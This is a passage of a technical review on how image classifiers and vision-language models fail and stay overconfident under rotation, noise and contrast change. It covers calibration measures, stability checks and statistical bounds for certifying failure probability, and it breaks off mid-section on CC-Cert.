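Rotation does not follow a straight line as contrast change does, because each pixel position receives values from different parts of the picture as the angle grows. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual pictures and found many small peaks and flat stretches, which make search methods that follow the slope work poorly. On CIFAR-10, such a search over angles and shifts left accuracy at 63% after 200 steps. Trying ten random combinations and keeping the worst lowered it to 20%, and trying every combination on a grid lowered it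 to 3%.

Interpolation causes some of the irregularity. Where stripes alternate between 0 and 1 from pixel to pixel, a source point halfway between two stripes gets the value 0.5, and the pattern vanishes. The loss of detail depends on the angle and the position in the picture, and rotating the picture back doesn't undo it. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that rotating twice with interpolation gives a different result from rotating once by the combined angle, which complicates certificates for rotation.

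In *Training or Architecture?* (2021), worst-case accuracy under rotation differed by more than 20% between interpolation methods. Networks trained against the worst rotations with bilinear interpolation were still vulnerable when the test rotations copied the nearest pixel instead. The range of angles at which a network misclassifies a picture therefore depends on the rotation software as well as on the picture and the network.

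The corners are another source of change. When a square picture turns by an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, the share of the new picture that has no source is

$$1 - \frac{2}{1 + \sin\theta + \cos\theta}$$

Rotating a square picture leaves empty corners that cover 7% of the frame at 10 degrees, 15% at 30 and 17% at 45. *TSS* avoids this variation by blackening everything outside a centred circle that touches the edges, so about 21% of the picture is black at every angle.

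Lost corners don't explain most of the failures. Engstrom and colleagues placed the pictures on a larger black canvas, so nothing was cut off, and trained networks on the padded pictures. These networks classified 12% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at all 31 angles, compared with 25% without the canvas. On ImageNet, the shares were 24% with the canvas and 45% without it. They also filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture instead of black, and accuracy dropped significantly when training and testing used different fillings.

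Rotation software leaves fainter traces too. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate how far a photograph had been turned. JPEG files store pictures in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the faint grid between the blocks turns with the picture. Some of the networks learned to estimate the angle from this grid instead of from the scene. A photograph taken with a tilted camera has no rotated grid, because the camera saves the file after the tilt. Woehrer removed the cue by saving each training picture again after rotation, and the best network then had an average error of 3.8 degrees. It is unknown whether the grid affects ordinary classifiers, but it is another difference between synthetic and real rotations.

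A quarter turn of a square picture needs no interpolation and cuts off no corners, so it helps isolate the effect of training on upright pictures. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, on marking the objects in a photograph. The overlap between the marked and true regions fell from 0.76 to 0.46 after a quarter turn and to 0.48 after an upside-down flip. Shifting the picture so that it wrapped around the edges left the overlap at 0.76. A variant without information about the position of each image patch did just as badly after a quarter turn. The result shows that a change of orientation does serious harm even when the pixels are undamaged, though the task was not classification.

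### Failing angles cluster in some pictures

Engstrom and colleagues also tested rotation without shifts, within ±30 degrees. The last column of the table shows how many pictures would be classified correctly at all 31 angles if each angle had the same, independent chance of failure.

| Collection | Upright | Random angle | All 31 angles | All 31 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 95.7% | 71.0% | 25% |
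| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 75.4% | 24.7% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% | under 0.001% |

Far more pictures are classified correctly at every angle than would be if errors at different angles were independent, so the errors must be concentrated in the remaining pictures. On CIFAR-10, the error rate at random angles is 24.6%, and 75.3% of pictures are misclassified at some angle. Those pictures are therefore misclassified, on average, at about a third of the angles, or 20 of the 60 degrees. The average is about 9 degrees for MNIST and 35 for ImageNet, where many pictures are misclassified even when upright.

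The angles at which a classifier misreads a picture often have gaps between them. It can be right at 10 and 20 degrees but wrong at 15, so testing only the largest angle can miss failures. Rotation can also correct errors. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), a small network misread 11 handwritten eights when they were upright but recognised each of them at some other angles.

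In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, training on rotated and shifted pictures raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at random angles from 75% to 91%, and the share of pictures classified correctly at all angles from 25% to 76%. On ImageNet, the same training raised these figures by only one or two points and lowered upright accuracy from 76% to 66%. Training on the worst of ten random transformations did better, with 61% of pictures classified correctly at all angles and no loss of upright accuracy.

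Clustering also limits how much voting can help. Engstrom and colleagues rotated each test picture by several random angles of up to 15 degrees, with small shifts, and used the most common label. On upright pictures, this raised the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations from 90.0% to 92.7%, but lowered that of the standard network from 92.6% to 80.4%, because voting replaced an upright view that the standard network handled well with many views it handled poorly.

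Recent results suggest that turning a picture upright before classification can work better than averaging over angles. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on ImageNet objects rotated and pasted onto new backgrounds in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*. A vision transformer, a more recent type of network, was right on 38.8% of the pictures and a ResNet-50 on 48.0%. The new backgrounds account for an unknown part of these errors. Lindner and colleagues then turned each picture to 17 evenly spaced angles and kept the version whose internal representation was closest to those of training pictures. With this method, the ResNet-50 was right on 60.7% of the pictures, compared with 54.9% when it averaged its predictions over 16 angles.

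On other datasets, rotating every image lowered accuracy on those that were already upright. A rule that changed only unusual-looking images avoided most of this loss but missed some rotated ones.

Models that describe pictures in words can also fail under rotation. Mithila (2026), in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, reports that Gemma-3 mistook an elderly man in a rotated photograph for an animal. The test covered only a handful of pictures, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often.

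### When rotation changes the true label

Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. If a network then gives "9" a probability of 0.98 and "6" a probability of 0.01, the misclassification score under the old label is 0.97, even though the network has classified the rotated image correctly. A few such cases can fill the top of the score distribution with correct predictions counted as confident errors.

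In practice, it is hard to say at what angle a rotated digit's correct label changes. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) trains on upright printed digits and tests at six angles from 15 to 90 degrees. It lists 2 and 5, and 6 and 9, as pairs that become hard to distinguish. *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023) clusters rotated handwritten digits without using labels. Its methods confuse sixes and nines, and accuracy rises significantly when the nines are removed.

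The range of harmless rotations differs from class to class. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) describes a method that learns this range for each class. The range was widest for the digits 0, 1 and 8, which look much the same after a half turn. The range for 7 was unexpectedly small, and the paper does not explain why.

Ambiguous labels explain only some of the errors. In *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020), a residual network classified digits from photographs of house numbers, where sixes and nines are usually indistinguishable after rotation. With these two digits excluded, its error rate was still 5.39% on rotated pictures, compared with 2.09% on upright ones. Black corners don't explain the difference either, because the rotated digits were cut from larger photographs and had none.

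### How the tails differ from those of noise

We can use the examples so far to compare the three corruptions on a single picture with two classes and a clean logit score of −4. The noise gives the logit score a spread of 2. The contrast factor is uniform between 0 and 1, with a grey score of +1. The rotation angle is uniform within ±30 degrees, with the steep curve from the start of the section.

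| Measure | Noise | Contrast | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit score | −4 | −1.5 | −3.6 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Failure probability | 2.3% | 20% | 5% |
| Confident errors | 0.5% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Highest possible score | no limit | 1 | 6 |

The severities of the three changes are arbitrary, so only the shapes of the score distributions can be compared. In a linear classifier, noise does not change the mean score, and scores have no upper limit, although extreme ones are very rare. Reducing contrast shifts the mean, and the score of a uniform grey image sets the limit. Rotation within a fixed range also has a highest score, at the peak of the curve of score against angle, but no simple formula gives its height. The claim about the tail fits an image whose curve has a narrow, high peak, but not one that is misclassified at a third of the angles.

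The difference also affects testing. Under Gaussian noise, more draws can always reveal a rarer and worse failure. Contrast change and rotation each have only one parameter, so testing a fine grid of settings soon finds nearly all the failures for a given picture. The remaining uncertainty is about which pictures the classifier will receive and which settings are likely.

None of the rotation studies reports the misclassification scores of the errors, so the height of real peaks is largely unknown. A result from Lindner and colleagues gives a hint. When they chose the angle by the overall size of the logits instead of by comparison with training pictures, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 48.3%. Large logits evidently don't indicate that a picture is upright, so a network can produce them at an angle where it gets the label wrong.

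## Why wrong predictions can stay confident

When noise, low contrast or rotation removes the evidence for the right class, a network's confidence usually falls, but often by much less than its accuracy.

### Softmax saturation

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the two logits:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

With two classes, a logit gap of 5 already gives 99.3% confidence. With more classes, the same gap gives less confidence because the small probabilities of the losing classes add up. The table shows the extreme case, in which all the losing classes have the same logit.

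| Logit gap | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 | 0.96 |

Softmax saturates at large gaps, so changes in the logits hardly alter its output. If a corruption halves the gap in the ten-class case from 10 to 5, confidence falls only from 0.9996 to 0.94. Training keeps widening the gaps, even on pictures that the network already classifies correctly, because cross-entropy shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

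Scaling up a classifier's logits makes its errors more confident but not more frequent. The linear classifier in the section on Gaussian noise had a margin of 4. At a spread of 2, it failed on 2.3% of noise draws, and about a quarter of those failures were confident errors, with a misclassification score above 0.5. Multiplying all its logits by 3 gives a margin of 12 and a spread of 6. The failure rate stays at 2.3%, but the share of failures that are confident errors rises to almost two thirds.

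### Confidence far from the training data

Networks that set negative internal signals to zero, a step known as ReLU, are piecewise linear: they divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) relies on the fact that an input multiplied by an ever larger factor $t$ eventually stays in a single region. From then on, the gap between two logits follows a straight line:

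$$g(t) = a\,t + b$$

With two classes, $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, the confidence is 0.73 at $t = 4$ and 0.993 at $t = 12$. The confidence approaches 1 as $t$ grows, unless the leading classes have exactly the same slope. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that piecewise-linear networks almost always make high-confidence predictions far from their training data.

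However, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, the limited range of pixel values keeps confidence on images from becoming arbitrarily high. Reducing contrast moves an image inwards, towards flat grey, and rotation only averages existing pixel values or adds black ones. The theorem explains why classifiers don't automatically have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't predict their confidence on a photograph with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$.

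Hein and colleagues also trained image networks to have low confidence far from the training data, even at the points near each chosen input where confidence was highest. This greatly reduced confidence there, while test error and confidence on the original task stayed about the same. The 2023 paper instead adds an extra class that takes over the probability far from the data. Neither method determines how confident a network should be on a noisy photograph of a cat, where the right answer is still "cat".

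Other evidence suggests that confidence can fall. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that a network's predictions often approach a fixed value as inputs move away from the training data. This value is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input, which for ten equally common classes would be 10% each. This finding is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem describes a limit at extreme distances and the finding describes a frequent tendency on inputs that people have tested.

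### Attractor classes

Corruption can also pull many different pictures towards the same label, which Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) call an attractor class in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. They ran corrupted pictures through four networks and averaged the class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, severe noise often raised the share of "frog", and blur often raised the share of "cat". On MNIST, rotation tended to pull labels towards the digit 2, while impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) pulled them towards 8.

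Some of the drift has a visible cause. Impulse noise fills the gaps in a 5 until it resembles an 8, and a bird in heavy noise can resemble a frog among leaves. At low contrast, a dog's fur and snout lose detail, and the remaining dark outline could be a cat's.

The networks misclassified an average of 21.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures at the mildest Gaussian noise and 49.2% at the third severity level. When Islam and colleagues kept only pictures that all four networks had classified correctly before the corruption, the error rate at the mildest noise was still 14.4%, so noise caused many errors even on easy pictures.

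These results don't show how confident the errors were. Suppose the four networks give "frog" an average probability of 0.5 and "bird" the other 0.5. All four may have been undecided, or two may have been certain of "frog" and two of "bird". If the picture shows a bird, only the second case contains confident errors, made by the two networks that chose "frog".

A network can assign every picture to the same class with low confidence. In Kalita and Singh's retinal scans, 47% of the training pictures belonged to the class "normal". If, for unreadable scans, a network used each class's share of the training pictures as its confidence, it would label them all "normal" with a confidence of 0.47, and none of these errors would pass the 0.5 threshold.

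### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort $N$ predictions into groups of similar confidence, often 10 or 15, and compare the accuracy of each group $B_m$ with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 pictures, each with a confidence of 0.98, so that all of them fall into one group:

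| Confident errors | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The first ten confident errors lower the expected calibration error (ECE), and with 40 it is the same as with none, because slight underconfidence on the correct predictions offsets large overconfidence on the wrong ones. Even perfect calibration allows confident errors, since 2% of predictions made with 0.98 confidence should be wrong.

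Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* that rare confidence values also have very little effect on the ECE. If five of 1,000 predictions have a confidence of 0.8 and all five are wrong, they add only 0.004 to it.

Computing the ECE separately for right and wrong predictions is more informative. The ECE of wrong predictions equals their average confidence, because their accuracy is zero, and the ECE of right predictions equals one minus their average confidence. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that both values rose consistently with corruption severity on CIFAR-10-C, so on average wrong predictions became more confident and right ones less confident. The networks were adapting to the corrupted pictures with TENT, a method that adjusts a network to make its predictions more certain, which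 may explain some of the rise.

### Temperature scaling under corruption

Engineers usually choose the temperature $T$ on clean images held out from training, which works well if later images are similar. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-10 images from 4.2% to 1.1%.

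Corrupted pictures can need a very different temperature from clean ones. Suppose a two-class network has an accuracy of 0.96 on clean pictures and a logit gap of 4 on each of them, which gives a confidence of 0.98. A temperature of $T = 1.26$ lowers the confidence to 0.96. Noise then reduces the gap to 3 and the accuracy to 0.60. The same temperature lowers the confidence on noisy pictures only from 0.95 to 0.92, so most of the overconfidence remains. Matching confidence to accuracy on the noisy pictures would require $T = 7.4$, which would lower the confidence on clean pictures to 0.63.

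Chakraborty and colleagues measured this problem with a vision transformer on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. They also tested their own method, which uses a higher temperature for predictions whose confidence ranks low compared with predictions on clean pictures. They fitted both methods using only clean pictures. The table gives the ECE in percent.

| Pictures | No scaling | One temperature | Temperature by rank |
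|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.8 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 1 | 25.4 | 22.5 | 6.1 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 55.5 | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Contrast, severity 1 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 49.7 | 45.0 | 19.6 |

Noise damaged calibration at the mildest severity, whereas contrast change did most of its damage between severities 4 and 5. The unscaled ECE for contrast was 23.1% at severity 4. Scaling with a single temperature removed little of the error, but it hardly helped this network on clean images either, so corruption isn't the only reason. The rank-based method did much better but still left errors of almost 20% at the highest severity.

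Scaling can also make calibration worse. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* reports that scaling often worsened it for a vision transformer under several corruptions, including shot and speckle noise. The corruptions it lists do not include Gaussian noise or contrast.

Even a well-chosen temperature leaves the predicted classes unchanged. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for networks that process medical images, several recalibration methods reduced ECE by 54% to 77% but hardly changed how well the networks separated the classes. On one dataset, two networks still separated the classes well under corruption, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. A new temperature might correct this miscalibration, but choosing it normally requires labelled images with the same corruption.

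Good calibration on clean pictures does not predict good calibration under corruption either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared networks pre-trained on satellite or aerial images with networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs. On two collections of colour images, both groups had an ECE of about 0.02 without clouds. Under severe simulated cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite and aerial group and 0.25 for the other. The satellite and aerial group's internal representations changed less under corruption, although they lost just as much useful information, so the final layer received little signal that would lower its confidence.

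Lehmann and colleagues also tried replacing the final layer with one based on a Gaussian process. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures, much like the temperature of 7.4 in the example.

### Checking whether a prediction is stable

If confidence is unreliable, a system could instead change the picture slightly and see whether the prediction survives. Kalita and Singh tested this idea with the six mild changes mentioned earlier, which include brightness, blur and JPEG compression as well as rotation, contrast and noise. For each picture, they computed the share $S$ of changes that kept the label and the average change $D$ in the top probability. They combined the two into a consistency score:

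$$C = \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12(1-D)$$

If five of six changes keep the label and the top probability moves by 0.06 on average, $C$ is 0.89. The study covered 201 evaluations, with three random seeds for each configuration. The table gives the AUC for separating right from wrong predictions on uncorrupted images.

| Networks | AUC of top probability | AUC of consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Four older convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.819 |
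| Three vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| 13 networks of mixed design | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Small ensembles | 0.854 | 0.786 |

Consistency was worse in every group, and in the older networks it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. It can help only if two pictures with the same logits, one classified correctly and one not, react differently to the mild changes. But among pictures with similar margins, the size of the logit movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUC of only 0.515. Stronger changes didn't help either. They lowered the AUC of consistency from 0.903 to 0.755 in the networks trained on CIFAR-10.

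Over all 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, consistency did slightly worse than the top probability (0.828 against 0.835), but under the four kinds of noise, including Gaussian, it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blur was the most useful single test. It partly removes noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Under noise, a score based on blur alone reached an AUC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

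Kalita and Singh then combined stability and confidence in one error detector and compared it with a detector that used confidence alone. The combined detector's gain was larger for corruptions that caused more overconfidence, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the 19 corruptions. Related corruptions, such as the four kinds of noise, tend to behave alike, so this is weaker evidence than 19 independent cases would provide.

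The gain also required labelled examples of a similar corruption. Under noise, the AUC gain depended on the pictures used to fit the detector:

| Pictures used for fitting | Gain under noise |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | 0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Clean pictures only | 0.009 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |

When blur was the unseen family, adding the stability check lowered the AUC by 0.046. The check is therefore useful for a camera with a known noise problem but adds almost nothing against an unexpected corruption.

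Wrong predictions can also be stable. When Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training data, the network classified only 9% of test pictures from these two classes correctly. Its predictions for them still stayed the same under 82% of the mild changes. Most of this effect disappeared from their comparison of accuracy and consistency after they corrected for the changed class shares.

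### A certificate that a label won't flip

The same study turned the $\sqrt{2}$ condition on the margin, described in the section on the misclassification score, into a certificate. For each picture in an unlabelled calibration set, Kalita and Singh computed

$$R(x) = \sqrt{2}\,\max_k \|\Delta z_k\|_2$$

where $\Delta z_k$ is the logit change caused by the $k$-th of the six mild changes. With 1,000 calibration pictures and an allowed risk $\beta$ of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest value of $R$. The method certifies a new picture if its margin exceeds this threshold. The chance that a picture receives a certificate and its label still flips is then at most 5%, provided that the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures.

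The bound held in all 84 test runs. At $\beta = 5\%$, the method certified 23.2% of pictures on average, ranging from 1.2% for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for the transformers on STL-10. In the worst run at this setting, 0.3% of pictures were certified but had their predictions flip. Certified pictures were classified correctly 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest.

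On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the threshold from clean data certified only 0.02% to 0.8%, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% of clean pictures in the same runs. None of the certified pictures flipped. This is weak support for the guarantee under corruption, because at most 0.8% of the pictures were certified and could have counted against it. The certificate also covers only the six mild changes, and a certified label can be wrong from the start.

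### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in words, so it can state its confidence as a number when asked. A program can also read the model's confidence from the probabilities it computed for the words of its answer. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared these two kinds of confidence in Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, which are far smaller than the leading models. The test used about 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers.

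| Qwen2-VL, strongest level of each change | Accuracy | AUC of stated confidence | AUC of internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 20 degrees | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Lost resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light with noise | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On the darkest pictures, its accuracy fell by 0.77, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and its internal confidence by 0.057. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42 on dark pictures, where its internal confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. SmolVLM rarely stated a usable confidence value.

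Internal confidence ranked errors well in most other conditions, but some of these results are based on very few errors. An accuracy of 0.99 on 100 pictures means one error, so the high values for clean and rotated pictures depend on the rank of a single wrong answer. The result for glare is stronger evidence because it is based on about 13 errors.

Ferdous also fitted a temperature on clean pictures and got 0.5, which raises confidence. This lowered the ECE on rotated pictures from 0.090 to 0.002 but increased it on dark pictures from 0.650 to 0.756. Raising confidence improves calibration when nearly all answers are right but worsens it when most are wrong.

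A larger test by Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, also points to confident errors. They gave 13 models 849 multiple-choice questions under 19 corruptions at five severities. Corruption turned 23% of the originally right answers into wrong ones. They measured the mismatch between confidence and correctness for each answer as one minus the confidence if the answer was right, and as the confidence itself if it was wrong.

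When a right answer turns wrong, the mismatch therefore rises by the old confidence plus the new confidence minus 1. The average rise was 0.679, and the old confidence can't exceed 1, so the new wrong answers had an average confidence of at least 0.679. Answers that were wrong both before and after corruption lost only 0.006 in confidence. Sui and colleagues selected questions that react to corruption, so the share of right answers that turned wrong doesn't carry over to ordinary use. They also warn against treating these option probabilities as calibrated.

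Noise still lowers the accuracy of much stronger models. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy visual noise reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84.2% to 73.6% on questions about pictures or video with sound and text. These accuracies don't show whether the model was confident in its additional errors. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) measured confidence and found values of roughly 60% to 100% even after the video, sound and text were replaced with unrelated content, although contradictory evidence is a different problem from a degraded picture.

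### Useful rankings and unreliable thresholds

Even when confidence is too high overall, it can still rank predictions usefully. On CIFAR-10-C, the top probability had an AUC of 0.835, so a correct prediction ranked above a wrong one in about five of six pairs. A system that sends its least confident predictions to a person would therefore catch many errors.

A fixed confidence threshold becomes less reliable when corruption lowers accuracy. Suppose 90% of right predictions and 20% of wrong ones pass it, on clean and corrupted pictures alike. At 95% accuracy, about 1% of the accepted predictions are wrong. If corruption lowers the accuracy to 40%, a quarter of them are wrong, although the threshold separates right from wrong predictions just as well as before. Overconfidence makes this worse by letting more wrong predictions pass. At the highest cloud severity in the tests by Lehmann and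 colleagues, the networks accepted nearly every picture while their average accuracy was 0.15.

Confidence can also help detect a drop in accuracy across a batch of pictures. One method uses labelled clean pictures to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of predictions above it equals the accuracy on those pictures. The share above the same threshold in a new, unlabelled batch is the estimate of accuracy on that batch. Kalita and Singh found that this estimate was off by an average of 4.9 percentage points on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 9.1 when the average confidence was used as the estimate. The method depends on confidence falling when accuracy does, so it would probably have missed most of the collapse in accuracy on the darkest food photographs.

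## Certifying the probability of failure under random corruption

The simplest way to get a probabilistic certificate is to count failures in random tests. Methods that also use the size of the scores can give far smaller probabilities from the same tests, but they depend on assumptions about the tail.

### Counting failures

Suppose a tester applies 3,000 independent random corruptions to a picture and the classifier gets all of them right. If its failure probability were $q$, this would happen with probability $(1-q)^{3000}$, which drops below 5% once $q$ exceeds 0.001. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1%. For $n$ draws without a failure and a confidence level of $1-\alpha$, the bound is

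$$u = 1-\alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

At 95% confidence the numerator is 3.0, so bounding the failure probability at one in a million takes about 3 million draws per image. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many draws, but lowering the bound by a factor of 1,000 takes 1,000 times as many.

If the classifier fails $k$ times, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives the exact limit. It is the failure probability $u$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a chance of exactly $\alpha$:

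$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives the solution as $u = F_\beta^{-1}(1-\alpha;\ k+1,\ n-k)$, a quantile of the beta distribution that standard statistical software can compute.

| Failures in 3,000 draws | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
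| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

The bound requires only independent draws from a fixed distribution. It works for any network and any corruption, whatever the softmax temperature.

The confidence level applies to each test separately. If a tester certifies 1,000 pictures at 95% confidence each, on average up to 50 of the bounds may be too low. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 bounds hold, the tester can divide $\alpha$ by 1,000, which raises the number of draws per picture from 3,000 to about 9,900 for the same bound of 0.1%.

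Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, also record the smallest margin among $N$ draws. They prove that if $N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+1\right)$, then with confidence $1-\delta$ at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all possible draws have a smaller margin. If the smallest recorded margin is positive, the probability of failure is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, with the same confidence. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 8,000 draws, while counting needs about 3,000.

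### Bounds that use the size of the score

Counting doesn't distinguish a picture that scores −0.9 on every draw from one that scores −0.01 on every draw. Suppose we know that a picture's score has a mean $\mu$ of −0.8 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.2 over all random draws. Cantelli's inequality limits the share of draws that lie at least $\lambda$ above the mean:

$$\Pr(S \ge \mu + \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}$$

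A failure requires $\lambda = 0.8$, so the bound is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or 5.9%. If the scores were Gaussian, a failure would lie four standard deviations above the mean and have a probability of about 0.003%. Cantelli's bound is almost 1,900 times larger because it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. It cannot be improved using the mean and standard deviation alone, because one distribution reaches it. If 5.9% of draws score exactly 0, which counts as an error, and the rest score −0.85, the mean is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2.

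Cantelli's inequality uses the mean and standard deviation, which in practice a tester has to estimate from draws. If fifty draws produce no failures, counting alone already bounds the probability of failure at 5.8%, so the inequality rarely helps.

Chernoff's method uses more of the distribution. For any positive $t$, a variable $Z$ reaches a threshold $d$ exactly when $e^{tZ}$ reaches $e^{td}$. Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative variable reaches a threshold with a probability of at most its mean divided by the threshold, then gives

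$$\Pr(Z \ge d) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]}{e^{td}}$$

The bound holds for every $t$, so the tester can choose the $t$ that makes it smallest. It falls quickly when large values are rare, but it requires the true average of $e^{tZ}$, to which rare large values contribute heavily. For the example, the results are:

| What we know about the scores | Method | Bound on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, and no score below −1 | Markov | 20% |
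| Mean and standard deviation | Cantelli | 5.9% |
| Average exponentials of a Gaussian | Chernoff | 0.03% |
| Full Gaussian shape | direct calculation | 0.003% |

The Gaussian rows can't apply to probability scores, because 16% of a Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation would lie below −1. The assumption that scores are Gaussian is more plausible for logits, and it holds exactly for a two-class linear classifier under Gaussian noise.

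In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) changed each pixel of computer-generated handwritten characters by a random amount of up to 0.05 or 0.1, and predicted the failure probability from the mean and standard deviation of the logit score. The predictions agreed well with those of a slower method, multilevel splitting, especially for the smaller changes. They then corrected the predictions with a regression fitted to a few dozen characters. By their estimates, the failure probability was below $10^{-5}$ for about 95% of characters and below $10^{-15}$ for about 74%. Direct tests can't confirm such small values, and the method gives no upper bound for an individual character.

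### Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average can fall below the true average. If $n$ independent values all lie in a range of width $w$, then

$$\Pr(\text{true average} - \text{sample average} \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/w^2}$$

A failure rate is an average of zeros and ones, so $w = 1$. For 3,000 draws without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 2.2% at 95% confidence, 22 times the exact bound. Hoeffding's bound is loose because it allows for the largest possible variance, which zeros and ones reach when half of all draws fail. A bound of one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion draws.

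Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance $\sigma^2$ of the individual values and replaces the right-hand side with

$$\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}b\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $b$ is a limit on how far a value can lie from its mean. If failures have probability $q$, the variance is $q(1-q)$, which is tiny when $q$ is small. The bound for 3,000 draws without a failure improves to 0.27%. For a plain count of failures, Clopper–Pearson is still better than both. Hoeffding and Bernstein are useful for averages of other quantities, such as losses, and for proofs about tests without a fixed length.

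### CC-Cert

*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) applies Chernoff's method to the change in a network's class probabilities. It tests the original network, whereas randomized smoothing replaces that network with a vote over many noisy copies of the picture.

Let $p$ be the vector of class probabilities for the clean picture and $p_T$ the one for the corrupted picture. The variable $Z$ is the largest change in any class probability, and $d$ is half the gap between the two highest clean probabilities:

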